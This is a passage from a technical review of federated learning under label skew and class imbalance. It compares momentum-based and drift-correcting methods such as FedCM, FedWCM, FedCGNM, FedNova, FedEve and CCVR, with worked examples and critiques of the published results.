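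Xu and colleagues tested FedCM on CIFAR-10 over 4,000 rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with about ten clients active per round.

| Clients | Label split | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD | FedCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Random | 82.8 | 85.4 | 87.9 |
| 100 | α = 0.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| 500 | Random | 74.7 | 79.2 | 86.9 |
| 500 | α = 0.6 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 86.2 |

FedCM's lead over FedAvg is almost as large on the random splits as on the skewed ones, so correcting label skew can explain only a small part of it. Most of the gain more likely comes from less noise between rounds. The best mixing weight tested was a = 0.1. Accuracy fell to 85.9% at both 0.01 and 0.3, and a = 1 is the same as FedAvg.

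FedCM's advantage was less reliable in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, which ran for 1,000 rounds at α = 0.3. FedCM beat FedAvg by ten points on CIFAR-100 with 100 clients, but on Tiny-ImageNet with 500 clients it reached 24.1%, compared with FedAvg's 29.5%.

### A proof that shared momentum helps

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Benefits Non-IID Federated Learning Simply and Provably*, analysed the same algorithm under the name FedAvg-M. If all N clients take part in every round, and a and the learning rates have suitable values, they prove that

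(1/T) Σ_t E‖∇F(w_t)‖² ≤ constant × (√(LDσ²/(NET)) + LD/T)

Here E‖·‖² on the left is an expected squared length, while the E under the square root is the number of local steps. D is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss, and L and σ² measure smoothness and gradient noise as before. Unlike the bound by Nair and colleagues, this one has no drift term that grows with label skew, and it holds without any limit on how much the clients' gradients differ. Cheng and colleagues describe the shared direction as an anchor. If a were 0, every client would take the same steps and drift would be zero, but the model would no longer learn from new gradients.

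Skew may still affect the choice of learning rate. Li and colleagues adapted the theorem for FedWCM, and in their version the limit on the local learning rate depends on the clients' squared gradients at the initial model. Larger gradients can make this limit tighter.

When only S of the N clients take part, Cheng and colleagues add SCAFFOLD's control variates to the shared direction. Without gradient noise, this changes a factor in the convergence bound from (N/S)^(2/3) to 1 + N^(2/3)/S. With 10 of 100 clients active, the factor falls from 4.6 to 3.2, ignoring constants.

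They also trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and 16 local steps per round. The shared direction clearly improved FedAvg's accuracy at both α = 0.5 and α = 0.1. They chose the learning rates by grid search, which makes this better evidence than a comparison at one fixed rate. But the proof, like the bound by Nair and colleagues, covers only the pooled loss, and the classes in the experiments were balanced across the pooled data. Neither the proof nor the experiments show how rare classes fare.

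### When FedCM fails on long-tailed data

Li and colleagues tested FedCM on data with a global class imbalance. For most datasets they used 100 clients, with ten active per round, and a local learning rate of 0.1. The table gives accuracy in per cent at α = 0.1.

| Dataset | Imbalance factor | FedAvg | FedCM | FedWCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 68.8 | 70.9 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 67.8 | 23.9 | 72.1 |
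| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 46.0 | 23.1 | 50.1 |
| SVHN | 0.1 | 87.4 | 6.7 | 90.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.05 | 84.1 | 49.8 | 84.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.01 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 37.3 | 24.0 | 38.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 27.4 | 31.4 | 32.4 |

On CIFAR-10, FedCM does slightly better than FedAvg when classes are balanced but fails to converge at imbalance factors of 0.1 and 0.01. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to minority collapse, in which the vectors of rare classes merge. They argue that momentum amplifies the gradients of common classes until those classes take over the neurons that rare classes need.

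The main evidence comes from measuring how concentrated the network's neuron activations are. In FedCM's long-tailed runs, concentration spiked repeatedly, and accuracy fell sharply at the same points. The spikes became larger and more frequent as the imbalance grew. With FedAvg, trained on the same data at an imbalance factor of 0.1, concentration declined without such spikes.

Because FedCM with a = 1 is FedAvg, this control is good evidence that the shared direction triggers the failure at these settings. It doesn't show that minority collapse is the mechanism, because changing the value of a also changes how the whole optimiser behaves. For example, a learning rate of 0.1 may be stable for FedAvg but too high for FedCM. Runs at several learning rates and mixing weights would help separate these explanations. A direct test of minority collapse would track the angles between the rare classes'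 classifier vectors, which neuron concentration doesn't measure.

Several results fit instability better than a steady bias towards common classes. FedCM's 6.7% accuracy on SVHN matches the share of zeros in the test set, so the model was probably labelling every image as 0. Minority collapse would make the model confuse rare classes but shouldn't stop it from recognising common ones. FedCM also did better on Fashion-MNIST at an imbalance factor of 0.01 than at 0.05. On CIFAR-100, it was less accurate than FedAvg when classes were balanced but more accurate at a factor of 0.1.

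Amplified class bias doesn't fully explain FedCM's failure. If it did, balancing the classes during local training should have largely fixed the problem, but a balanced sampler raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an imbalance factor of 0.1 only from 23.9% to 39.9%. A shortage of active clients doesn't explain the failure either. At α = 0.6 and the same imbalance factor, FedCM scored 10.0%, the level of random guessing, even with 80% of clients active.

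A plot of FedCM's accuracy by class at α = 0.6 gives some evidence of class bias. Accuracy fell sharply as classes became rarer and was close to zero for the rarest. Global imbalance may bias the shared direction and make training less stable, but these experiments don't separate the two effects.

### FedWCM's remedy

FedWCM changes FedCM in two ways. The server gives more weight to clients with globally rare classes when it computes the shared direction, and it adjusts the mixing weight a in every round. Client k first gets a score

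s_k = Σ_c |1/C − π(c)| π_k(c)

and the server makes its weight proportional to exp(s_k/τ), where τ is smaller when the global imbalance is greater.

Li and colleagues describe a high score as a sign of globally scarce data, but the absolute value in their formula also gives high scores to clients whose classes are too common. With ten classes whose sizes shrink by a constant ratio and an imbalance factor of 0.1, the most common class makes up 24.5% of the pool and the rarest 2.4%. A client that holds only the most common class scores 0.145, and one that holds only the rarest scores 0.076. Without the absolute value, the scores would be −0.145 and 0.076, which would match the description. The error may be only in the printed formula.

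The mixing weight a causes a similar confusion. Its value for the next round starts from 0.1 and rises when the active clients have higher scores than average. The paper describes this as increasing the momentum, but in its update rule a multiplies the client's own gradient, so clients follow the shared direction less when a is higher.

FedWCM beat FedAvg in every row of the table, by 0.2 to 4.9 points. The paper gives two sets of numbers for CIFAR-10 at an imbalance factor of 0.1. FedAvg scores 67.8% and FedWCM 72.1% in one place, and they score 62.3% and 66.3% in the other. The gap is about four points both times. The source of the gain is less clear. The server also moves the global model along the reweighted direction, so giving more influence to clients with rare classes might have helped without any momentum.

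The advantage nearly disappeared when clients had very different amounts of data. A larger client takes more local steps, so it adds the shared direction more often. FedWCM-X, a version that scales each client's learning rate to compensate, reached 62.4% on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 and an imbalance factor of 0.1, compared with 62.2% for FedAvg.

### FedCGNM: a normalised buffer for each group of classes

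Park, Klabjan and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Grouped Normalized Momentum and Faster Hyperparameter Exploration to Tackle Class Imbalance*, address rare classes inside the client's optimiser. Their method, FedCGNM, sorts a client's classes by size and splits them into a common group and a rare group, choosing the split that makes class sizes within each group as similar as possible. Each group h has its own buffer, which starts at zero in every round:

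m_h ← μm_h + (1 − μ)g_h, then w_k ← w_k − η Σ_h m_h/(‖m_h‖ + δ)

Here g_h is the part of the batch gradient from group h, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each group adds a vector of length close to 1, however many examples it has. In the earlier batch of nine As and one B, if the embeddings all have the same length and the As share one embedding, the first classifier gradient from the As is nine times as long as the one from B. After normalisation they are equally long. A class the client doesn't have still contributes nothing.

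Normalising also removes most of the step-size problem from comparisons of momentum. With two groups, no step can be longer than 2η, so changing μ mainly changes the direction. FedCGNM without momentum is therefore a fairly clean control. The table gives F1 scores at α = 0.5, and all methods in it also resample rare classes. The smaller setting has five clients, who all take part in every round, while the larger has 20, half of whom take part in each round.

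| Dataset | Imbalance factor | Clients | FedAvg | FedCGNM without momentum | FedCGNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.785 | 0.822 | 0.832 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.537 | 0.583 | 0.590 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.694 | 0.736 | 0.744 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.382 | 0.451 | 0.467 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.211 | 0.246 | 0.254 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.171 | 0.179 | 0.185 |

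In most of these rows, normalising accounts for the larger part of the gain. Momentum adds a small but consistent 0.006 to 0.016. It probably helps because a rare group's gradient comes from few examples and is noisy, and the momentum buffer averages it over several steps. Without that averaging, normalising gives a noisy direction the same length as a reliable one.

On a random split, μ = 0.5 worked best, although the differences were often small. On CIFAR-10 with five clients and an imbalance factor of 0.01, the score was 0.705 without momentum, 0.743 at μ = 0.5 and 0.711 at μ = 0.9. Using more groups gave worse results. With 20 clients and an imbalance factor of 0.05, going from two groups to four reduced the F1 score on CIFAR-10 from 0.801 to 0.715. Validation loss also began to rise earlier, which suggests overfitting to the rarest classes.

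The paper includes a test on about 780,000 real images of computer chips from five factories, and 1.7% of the images show defects. The manufacturer's score runs from 0 to 100 and balances missed defects against false alarms. FedAvg stalled at around 73, normalised groups without momentum reached about 85, and adding momentum raised the score slightly further.

### Adam-type optimisers on clients

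Adam and its variant AdamW, which is commonly used for transformers, keep a second buffer v. This buffer is a running average of squared gradients, and the optimizer divides each parameter's step by √v. If the buffers are reset at the start of a round, the first step moves every parameter by about η, regardless of the size of its gradient.

Adam can cause drift even with one local step, because each client rescales its gradient before the server averages the updates. Suppose three equal clients have gradients of 4, −1 and −1 for some parameter. The average is 0.67, so FedAvg with plain gradient descent lowers the parameter. With Adam, one client lowers it by η and the other two raise it by η, so the averaged parameter rises. The bound by Nair and colleagues assumes plain gradient descent, so it doesn't cover this error.

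Adam may also prolong the damage to classes missing from a client's data. Once the model has stopped predicting these classes, their classifier vectors receive only small gradients. Adam with fresh buffers divides each gradient by its own size, so the step is still full length unless the gradient is nearly as small as the constant in Adam's denominator.

Recent papers report more drift with these optimisers. *FedAdamW* (2025) found that clients training with AdamW drifted further apart than those using plain gradient descent on non-IID data, and that their estimates of v varied widely. Clients in this setup also reset their buffers to zero each round, although v, with its decay rate of 0.999, would normally average over about a thousand steps. *Taming Preconditioner Drift* (2026) addresses a related problem in second-order optimisers, which rescale gradients using estimates of curvature.

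Privacy protection can worsen the problem. *DP-FedAdamW* (2026) studied clients that clip their gradients and add random noise to hide individual records. The noise inflates v and makes it more variable. AdamW sometimes did worse than plain gradient descent on transformer models.

Synchronising the buffers seems to help here too. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.2, SMoFi with periodic server averaging of both buffers learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the other momentum methods, whether the optimiser was Adam or AdamW.

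## How drift passes from one round to the next

The averaged encoder and classifier parameters carry over from one round to the next, as does any server momentum buffer or broadcast direction such as FedCM's. The clients' own buffers usually start each round empty. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, attribute this to the stateless design of federated learning, in which clients keep nothing between rounds. SCAFFOLD is an exception because its clients store control variates.

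Since every broadcast gives the clients a common starting point again, only a shift in the average can build up from round to round.

### A two-client example that settles

Suppose two equally weighted clients have the losses F_1 = ½(w − 1)² and F_2 = 2(w + 1)². Their own optima are 1 and −1, and their average loss is lowest at w = −0.6. With η = 0.1, each local step multiplies client 1's distance from its optimum by 0.9 and client 2's by 0.6. After E steps from the broadcast model w, the clients are at

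w_1 = 1 + 0.9^E (w − 1) and w_2 = −1 + 0.6^E (w + 1)

The server averages them to get the next broadcast model:

w ← ½(0.9^E + 0.6^E) w − ½(0.9^E − 0.6^E)

The model stops moving when both sides are equal, which happens at

w* = −(0.9^E − 0.6^E)/(2 − 0.9^E − 0.6^E)

Every round multiplies the distance to w* by ½(0.9^E + 0.6^E). This factor is below 1, so the model always settles.

| Local steps per round | After one round from −0.6 | Settles at | Distance to w* is multiplied by |
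|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.600 | −0.600 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −0.576 | −0.542 | 0.59 |
| 10 | −0.278 | −0.208 | 0.18 |
| Until convergence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drift levels off here. With ten local steps per round, the first round accounts for 82% of the drift, and the next two bring the model to −0.221 and −0.210. Once the model has settled, the clients still move to 0.58 and −1.00 in every round, but the average of those two points is where they started. The average loss stays at 0.99 instead of 0.80. Going back to one local step per round would reverse the drift, shrinking the error by a quarter each round.

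The fixed point minimizes a different loss. Over E steps, client k moves by −ηs_k∇F_k(w), where s_k is its effective number of steps. When E = 10, s_1 is 6.5 and s_2 is only 2.5, because client 2 gets close to its optimum early and its later gradients are tiny. The server's update therefore descends the gradient of s_1F_1 + s_2F_2, which weights client 1's loss 2.6 times as heavily as client 2's.

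*Linear Convergence in Federated Learning* (2021) proves that, at a fixed learning rate, FedProx and FedNova, the method of Wang and colleagues, both amount to gradient descent on a surrogate loss. A larger learning rate distorts that loss more. The surrogate has the right minimum if clients take one local step or all have the same loss. In the two-client example with ten steps, reducing the learning rate η to 0.01 moves the fixed point to −0.556, and reducing it to 0.001 moves it to −0.596. The drift terms in the convergence bound in *Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning*, by Lee and colleagues, also shrink with η, since each has a factor of η or η².

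### FedNova and unequal numbers of local steps

A smaller learning rate doesn't help when clients take different numbers of steps. Wang and colleagues show this for losses of the form ½‖w − w_k*‖², where w_k* is client k's optimum. Even at a very small learning rate, FedAvg settles at the average of the w_k* weighted by the clients' step counts. If client 1 in the example above took 20 steps per round and client 2 took five, the fixed point would approach 0 instead of −0.6 as the learning rate approached zero.

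Their general theorem covers non-convex losses. If client k takes E_k plain gradient steps, FedAvg approaches a stationary point of a surrogate loss that gives the client a weight v_k proportional to (n_k/n)E_k. The gradient of the true loss may then stay above zero, with a floor of up to

2κ² Σ_k (n_k/n − v_k)²/v_k

for its squared length, where κ² measures how much the client gradients differ. They also construct a case in which a floor of this order is unavoidable.

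When clients make the same number of passes over their data, each takes steps in proportion to its dataset size n_k, so its weight v_k in the surrogate loss grows with n_k². A client with 900 of 1,000 images gets 99% of the weight. Under label skew, unequal step counts change the class mix the model effectively trains on. Suppose two equally large clients have A/B mixes of 90/10 and 10/90, and the first takes three times as many steps. The pooled data are balanced, but the surrogate loss weights classes A and B 70/30.

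FedNova divides each client's movement Δ_k by its number of steps before averaging:

w ← w + Ē Σ_k (n_k/n) Δ_k/E_k, with Ē = Σ_k (n_k/n) E_k

FedNova removes the error caused by unequal step counts but not the error caused by differences in curvature. When all clients take the same number of steps, its formula reduces to FedAvg, so in the example where each client takes ten steps, FedNova also settles at −0.208.

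Wang and colleagues tested FedNova on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, with 16 clients that took between 16 and 408 local steps per round. After 100 rounds, FedNova reached 66.3% accuracy and FedAvg 60.7%; with local momentum, FedNova reached 73.3% and FedAvg 65.3%. *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) later compared the two methods using 100 clients, with ten active per round. FedNova beat FedAvg by two points at α = 0.5, but at α = 0.1 it reached only 28.1% against FedAvg's 46.5%, and at α = 0.05 it did no better than random guessing.

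One possible reason is that FedNova's weights don't sum to one. If one client has 900 images and another has 100, and each takes local steps in proportion to its number of images, each client's movement gets a weight of 0.82. The server then moves 1.64 times as far as it would with an average. Client sizes vary more as α falls in this kind of split, so the overshoot would get worse with skew.

Reweighting clients can also reduce accuracy on classes that only one client has. *Differentially Private Federated Class-Incremental Learning for EEG Mental State Classification* (2026) describes a system in which one client held about 85% of the samples. When clients were weighted by sample count, accuracy fell from 47–49% after the first round to 40% after the eighth, as that client came to dominate the average. With equal weights, accuracy rose from 25% to 43% over 15 rounds but fell towards zero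 on the two classes that only the large client had. Weighting by the square root of the sample count was a workable compromise, with 46.6% accuracy on five classes after seven rounds.

### What changes in a neural network

The two-client model settles because both losses are bowl-shaped and every round pulls the average towards a single point. A network's loss has many minima, and a temporary shift can change which one training reaches. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1. If drift in an early round moves w from 0.1 to −0.1, accurate gradients will then take it to −1 instead of 1, so removing the cause of the drift later doesn't undo its effect. The theorem of Wang and colleagues allows for this, since it guarantees convergence to a stationary point of the surrogate loss but not to any particular one.

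However, a lasting shift in the parameters may do no harm, for instance if it only rotates the embeddings and the classifier together. So the example explains reasonably well why drift can level off, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much of the drift ends up in the embeddings.

### Clients that report often

Participation is another way for one client's data to gain weight over the rounds. In the system that Fang and colleagues analyse, the server waits for a fixed time and then aggregates whatever has arrived, so slow clients often miss the round. Their Theorem 2 describes the classifier it broadcasts. Let φ_t be that classifier in round t, μ the decay rate of the server's momentum, and ξ_s the sum of the updates that clients reported in round s, weighted by data size. Then

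φ_(t+1) = φ_t − (ξ_(t+1) + μξ_t + μ²ξ_(t−1) + … + μ^t ξ_1)

Each report adds a term, so a client that reports often pulls the broadcast classifier towards its own data more often. (The published statement has φ_t on both sides, which would force the sum to be zero. The proof derives the version given here.)

The theorem assumes very little beyond the server's update rule. It expands the momentum formula and takes the clients' updates as given, so it can't show how far the classifier moves or whether the movement stops. In the two-client example, client 2's gradient grows as the model moves away from that client's optimum, so even occasional updates from client 2 would limit the shift.

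Momentum doesn't cause the bias either. It spreads each update over more rounds but doesn't change the ratio of the clients' average weights. If one client reports every round and another every fifth round, the first sends five times as many updates with or without momentum. At μ = 0.9, the ratio of their weights in the momentum buffer varies between about 4 and 6 within each five-round cycle, but the ratio of their average weights is still 5.

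Fang and colleagues are right, though, that the bias acts from the first batch of a round, when the client still has the broadcast classifier. The earlier example of two clients, one with nine As and one B and the other with one A and nine Bs, illustrates the size of the bias. If both clients report after their first classifier step, the averaged classifier pulls an A image's embedding in the direction (0.19, −0.13). If only the client with nine As reports, the direction is (0.40, −0.02), about 32 degrees away. Every client that receives this classifier starts with that pull, whatever its own labels are.

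To correct the drift, Fang and colleagues split an embedding into an invariant part and projections onto two drift directions, one for the server's optimiser and one for the client's. However, direction alone isn't enough to separate drift from useful class information. They define the server's drift direction as parallel to a broadcast classifier vector, and an embedding's projection onto that vector determines its score for the corresponding class. Without that component, the embedding would score zero for the class under the broadcast classifier.

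### Period drift and FedEve

Even if all clients report equally often in the long run, each round has its own mix. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedEve*, call the resulting error period drift and define it as

E‖(1/S) Σ_k ∇F_k(w) − ∇F(w)‖²

where the sum runs over the S clients selected in a round and the expectation is over the selection. Client drift needs several local steps, but period drift occurs even with one.

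The measure of label skew I gives the size of its label part. If S of N equally large clients take part, the expected squared distance between their combined class proportions and the pooled ones is

(I/S)(N − S)/(N − 1)

For I = 0.6 and ten of 100 clients taking part, this is 0.055. It is zero when all clients take part. Errors from different rounds tend to cancel, but each one enters the next broadcast model before later errors can offset it. In the two-client example with ten local steps, the model would alternate between 0.31 and −0.99 indefinitely if the clients took turns instead of training together.

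Shen and colleagues trained FedAvg with client drift, with period drift, with both and with neither. At α = 0.01, client drift alone left training close to the IID run, while period drift alone made it unstable. The combination gave the worst result. These results may depend on their settings, because clients in the main experiments made one pass over their data at a learning rate of 0.01, which keeps client drift small, and only ten clients took part in each round.

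Their method, FedEve, treats the server's momentum as a prediction of the next update and the clients' average update as a noisy observation of it. The server combines the two in the manner of a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements:

M ← M + G(Δ − M), with G = V/(V + R)

Here M is the momentum, Δ the average client update, V the estimated variance of the prediction and R the estimated variance of the observation. The server estimates R from how much the clients' updates differ. It raises V by a term that measures how far M lies from Δ. When clients disagree strongly, G is small and the server relies on its momentum. With G = 1 it would ignore the momentum, as FedAvg does. (The published theorem on the combined mean leaves V out of the denominator, but the algorithm has it right.)

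The filter models both drifts as zero-mean Gaussian noise that is independent of the current model. This assumption is plausible for period drift if the server picks clients at random, but it fails for client drift in the two-client example, where ten local steps push the model away from −0.6 in the same direction every time.

The table gives accuracy in per cent after 1,500 rounds.

| Dataset | α | FedAvg | FedAvgM | FedEve |
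|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 1 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| FEMNIST | 0.1 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 82.7 |
| FEMNIST | 0.01 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 44.7 | 45.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 30.1 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

FedEve beats FedAvg by up to 2.8 points, but ordinary server momentum already achieves more than half of that gain. FedEve's lead over server momentum is about one point at most, and on FEMNIST at α = 0.01 it is smaller than the variation between runs. FedEve's practical advantage is having no decay rate to tune. SCAFFOLD fell to 5.1% on FEMNIST and 1.0% on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.01. Shen and colleagues attribute this to stale control variates and clients with unusually many local steps.

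### Forgetting across rounds

Much of the evidence on what passes between rounds comes from research on forgetting, a term from continual learning for a network losing its ability to perform old tasks as it learns new ones. The extreme case is a client that never receives anyone else's model. In *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), a study of activity recognition, each client lacked one class, and models trained only on local data scored zero on the missing class.

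Lee and colleagues, who introduced the method FedNTD, tracked each class's accuracy on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds. With a random split, all classes improved together. With a skewed split (α = 0.1), accuracy on a class that one broadcast model recognised well often dropped sharply in the next. They also tested each client's model on a label mix that favours the classes the client lacks. Accuracy on this mix fell steeply during local training, and averaging didn't fully restore it.

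They measured this by finding the class that most activates each neuron, then counting how many neurons kept the same class from one model to another. The table gives the percentages for a 128-neuron layer near the output in round 200 of FedAvg.

| Split | Old global model and client models | Old and new global models |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77 | 90 |
| Two blocks of single-class data per client | 49 | 61 |
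| α = 0.05 | 51 | 59 |

With a random split, local training changed the preferred class of 23% of the neurons, and averaging reversed more than half of that change. At α = 0.05, local training changed the preferred class of 49%, and averaging reversed only about 15% of that change. This is some of the more direct evidence that changes inside the encoder persist after aggregation, but it covers one round, and a neuron that changes its preferred class isn't necessarily worse.

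Lee and colleagues measured forgetting over a whole run as the drop from each class's best accuracy in any round to its final accuracy, averaged over classes. For FedAvg, this drop rose from 0.28 at α = 0.5 to 0.51 at α = 0.1 and 0.71 at α = 0.05. They report that methods with less forgetting are more accurate, but forgetting is calculated from final accuracy, so part of this correlation follows from the definition.

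The measure is also a weaker sign of lost knowledge than its name suggests. Adding it to the final accuracy gives the average of the classes' best accuracies. For FedAvg at α = 0.05, the final accuracy was 28% and this average was 99%. The model probably labelled nearly everything as one class in some rounds and as another class in others, since a model this weak is very unlikely to have learned every class almost perfectly at some point. The measure would then mostly reflect a prediction bias that changes from round to round, as period drift would produce.

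FedNTD trains clients to preserve the broadcast model's predictions for the incorrect classes. For an image of class y, the client removes y from the softmax and penalises differences between its own probabilities for the other classes and the broadcast model's. The client needs no images of the classes it lacks. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to 40.2% at α = 0.05 and from 46.5% to 54.4% at α = 0.1. The share of neurons that kept their preferred class between global models rose from 59% to 86% at α = 0.05. The method also preserves the broadcast model's mistakes, and Lee and colleagues warn that a biased global model will pass its bias on to the clients.

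Aljahdali, Abdelmoniem and colleagues (2024), in *Flashback*, add up only the losses from one round to the next:

F_t = −(1/C) Σ_c min(0, A_t(c) − A_(t−1)(c))

where A_t(c) is the global model's accuracy on class c after round t. If two classes go from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%, average accuracy stays at 50% but F_t is 0.3. They distinguish local forgetting, which happens on the clients, from aggregation forgetting, in which the average does worse on a class than some client's model did. The second kind needs care. A client that has mostly one class may recognise it almost perfectly by predicting it too often, and a fall in that score after averaging can be an improvement.

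Flashback trains clients to match the broadcast model, then trains the averaged model on a small public dataset to match the clients' models and its own predecessor. Each model being matched has more influence on the classes it was trained on more often. This works less well when the clients' data change over time, because the example counts that set this influence never fall. *FlashbackCL* (Ojewale, Chis and colleagues, 2026) lets old counts fade and gives clients a class-balanced store of past examples. On CIFAR-10 with 50 clients and shifting data, this raised accuracy from about 52% to between 55.7% and 57.5%, mostly because of the stored examples. It gained 3.5 points on CIFAR-100 when the data didn't shift, so keeping old examples seems to help with ordinary label skew too.

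None of these scores distinguishes a temporary drop in accuracy from a permanent loss very well. *FedKPer* (2026), which uses medical data, comes closer with a score for how far accuracy falls below its previous best before it recovers. If a model's accuracy keeps recovering, its encoder has probably not lost much of what it learned.

### Averaging over time on the server

If much of the damage is swinging, smoothing the global model should help. Reguieg, El Kamili and Sabir (2026), in *FedEMA-Distill*, combine smoothing with distillation. Clients train as usual but upload only their predictions on a set of public, unlabelled images. The server averages the predictions, trains its current model w_t for a few steps to match them, and gets a new model u. It then broadcasts

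w_(t+1) = βw_t + (1 − β)u, with β = 0.9

This is an exponential moving average, but because the server also starts its training from w_t, the formula only shrinks the server's step to a tenth of the distance from w_t to u.

Suppose we apply smaller steps in the two-client example, but to averaged parameters instead of predictions. When the clients take turns, the model then swings between −0.18 and −0.26 instead of between 0.31 and −0.99. It still stays around −0.22, far from the optimum at −0.6. The smaller steps remove most of the period drift but don't change the bias from local training.

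The closest control in the experiments is FedDF, which uses distillation without the moving average. The table shows accuracy in per cent at α = 0.1, with a fifth of the clients active in each round.

| Dataset | FedAvg | FedAvgM | FedDF | FedEMA-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.2 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.0 | 60.5 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| FEMNIST | 85.0 | 85.7 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
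| AG News (text) | 90.7 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 92.0 |

FedEMA-Distill scores 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than FedDF, though some of that gain may come from other differences, such as a higher distillation temperature. In a separate test of the averaging factor β, setting it to 0 made training noisier and final accuracy slightly lower, while setting it to 0.99 made learning too slow. Reguieg and colleagues also report a smaller spread in accuracy between clients, about 15 points instead of 18. The public images came from the same datasets as the clients' own, which makes distillation easier but is hard to arrange in practice.

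### Few measurements of the embeddings themselves

Very few studies follow embeddings from round to round. Most of the evidence above consists of accuracy scores, which don't separate changes in the encoder from changes in the classifier. The neuron counts of Lee and colleagues compare two successive global models at a single point in training. In *Latent Information Sharing*, Lee and colleagues plotted the mean embeddings of each class on ten clients and found them widely scattered under FedAvg, but the plot covers only one point in training. Work on whether a network's internal circuits remain stable across rounds is a partial exception.

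A simple experiment could fill this gap by running the same held-out images through every broadcast model, comparing the embeddings with those from the previous round and from much earlier rounds, and fitting a linear probe each time. It would need an IID run with the same settings as a control, because embeddings also change during ordinary learning. Without these measurements, it is hard to say whether embedding drift levels off as quickly as the two-client example suggests or continues long after accuracy has stopped improving.

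## Whether the embeddings or the classifier fail

When a global model does badly on a class, the problem may be in the encoder or the classifier. Local training on skewed data, followed by averaging, may destroy class information in the embeddings, or the information may survive but the classifier no longer uses it correctly.

Suppose an encoder places class A at (1, 0) and class B at (0, 1), and the classifier vectors are φ_A = (1, 0.8) and φ_B = (0, 0.6). An example from B scores 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so the model labels everything as A and is 50% accurate on balanced data. A new classifier trained on the same embeddings would be 100% accurate. If the encoder instead placed both classes at (0.5, 0.5), no classifier could do better than chance. Most of the evidence therefore comes from freezing the encoder, training a new classifier on balanced data and measuring how much accuracy recovers.

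### An early case against the classifier

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients at α = 0.1. They ran the same test images through the clients' models and compared each layer's output using CKA. Similarity between clients fell with depth and was lowest at the classifier. The lengths of the classifier vectors were also much more uneven than in an IID run.

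The last layer's output also carries the differences from every layer before it, so low similarity there doesn't prove that the last layer is the cause. Zhu and colleagues saw this build-up when they compared models just before and after averaging. Apart from the classifier, deeper layers' parameters changed less, but their outputs changed more.

Retraining is a better test. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Luo and colleagues' FedAvg models. The last column gives accuracy after they retrained only the classifier on all clients' data, which a real server could not do. The column before it gives accuracy with CCVR, their practical substitute.

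| Dataset | α | FedAvg | With CCVR | Classifier retrained on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 68.6 | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 64.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 52.3 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| CINIC-10 (ten classes) | 0.5 | 60.2 | 70.0 | 73.5 |

Retraining the classifier improved accuracy in every case, and by 13 points on CINIC-10. Normalising the classifier's vectors or penalising their movement during training changed accuracy by about a point at most. Luo and colleagues concluded that the classifier was the main cause of the poor results.

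The same results are a good reason to doubt this. Going from α = 0.5 to α = 0.05 on CIFAR-10 lowered FedAvg's accuracy by 16.3 points. With the classifier retrained on all the data, the drop was still 15.0 points, so nearly all of the extra damage from heavier skew was in the encoder. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating the classifier can't restore IID accuracy under heavy skew, and that learning good embeddings matters more.

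### CCVR: retraining on synthetic embeddings

CCVR, short for classifier calibration with virtual representations, runs once, after federated training has finished.

1. The server sends the final encoder to the clients.
2. For each class c it holds, client k computes the mean μ_kc and covariance S_kc of its n_kc embeddings, and sends them to the server.
3. The server combines them into a mean and covariance for the whole class.
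4. It draws synthetic embeddings from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance, and retrains the classifier on them.

With n_c examples of class c in total, step 3 uses

μ_c = Σ_k (n_kc/n_c) μ_kc

S_c = [Σ_k (n_kc − 1) S_kc + Σ_k n_kc μ_kc μ_kcᵀ − n_c μ_c μ_cᵀ]/(n_c − 1)

Because all clients use the same encoder, these are exactly the mean and covariance of the pooled embeddings. Step 4 is approximate because real embeddings needn't be Gaussian. CCVR still achieved between half and three-quarters of the gain from retraining on all the data. On CIFAR-100, even that retraining hardly helped. Luo and colleagues suggest that, with only 500 training images per class, the encoder had not separated the classes well.

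CCVR reveals the clients' class counts, although it doesn't send raw images. If a client has only one image of a class, the class mean it sends is that image's exact embedding.

Ma and Obuchi propose a related correction in their theory of federated regression. If clients share the means and covariances of their targets once, the server can adjust the local objectives so that the shared last layer's WWᵀ matches its centrally trained value after one round. This assumes exact local optimisation and the same rule as before for choosing among equivalent solutions.

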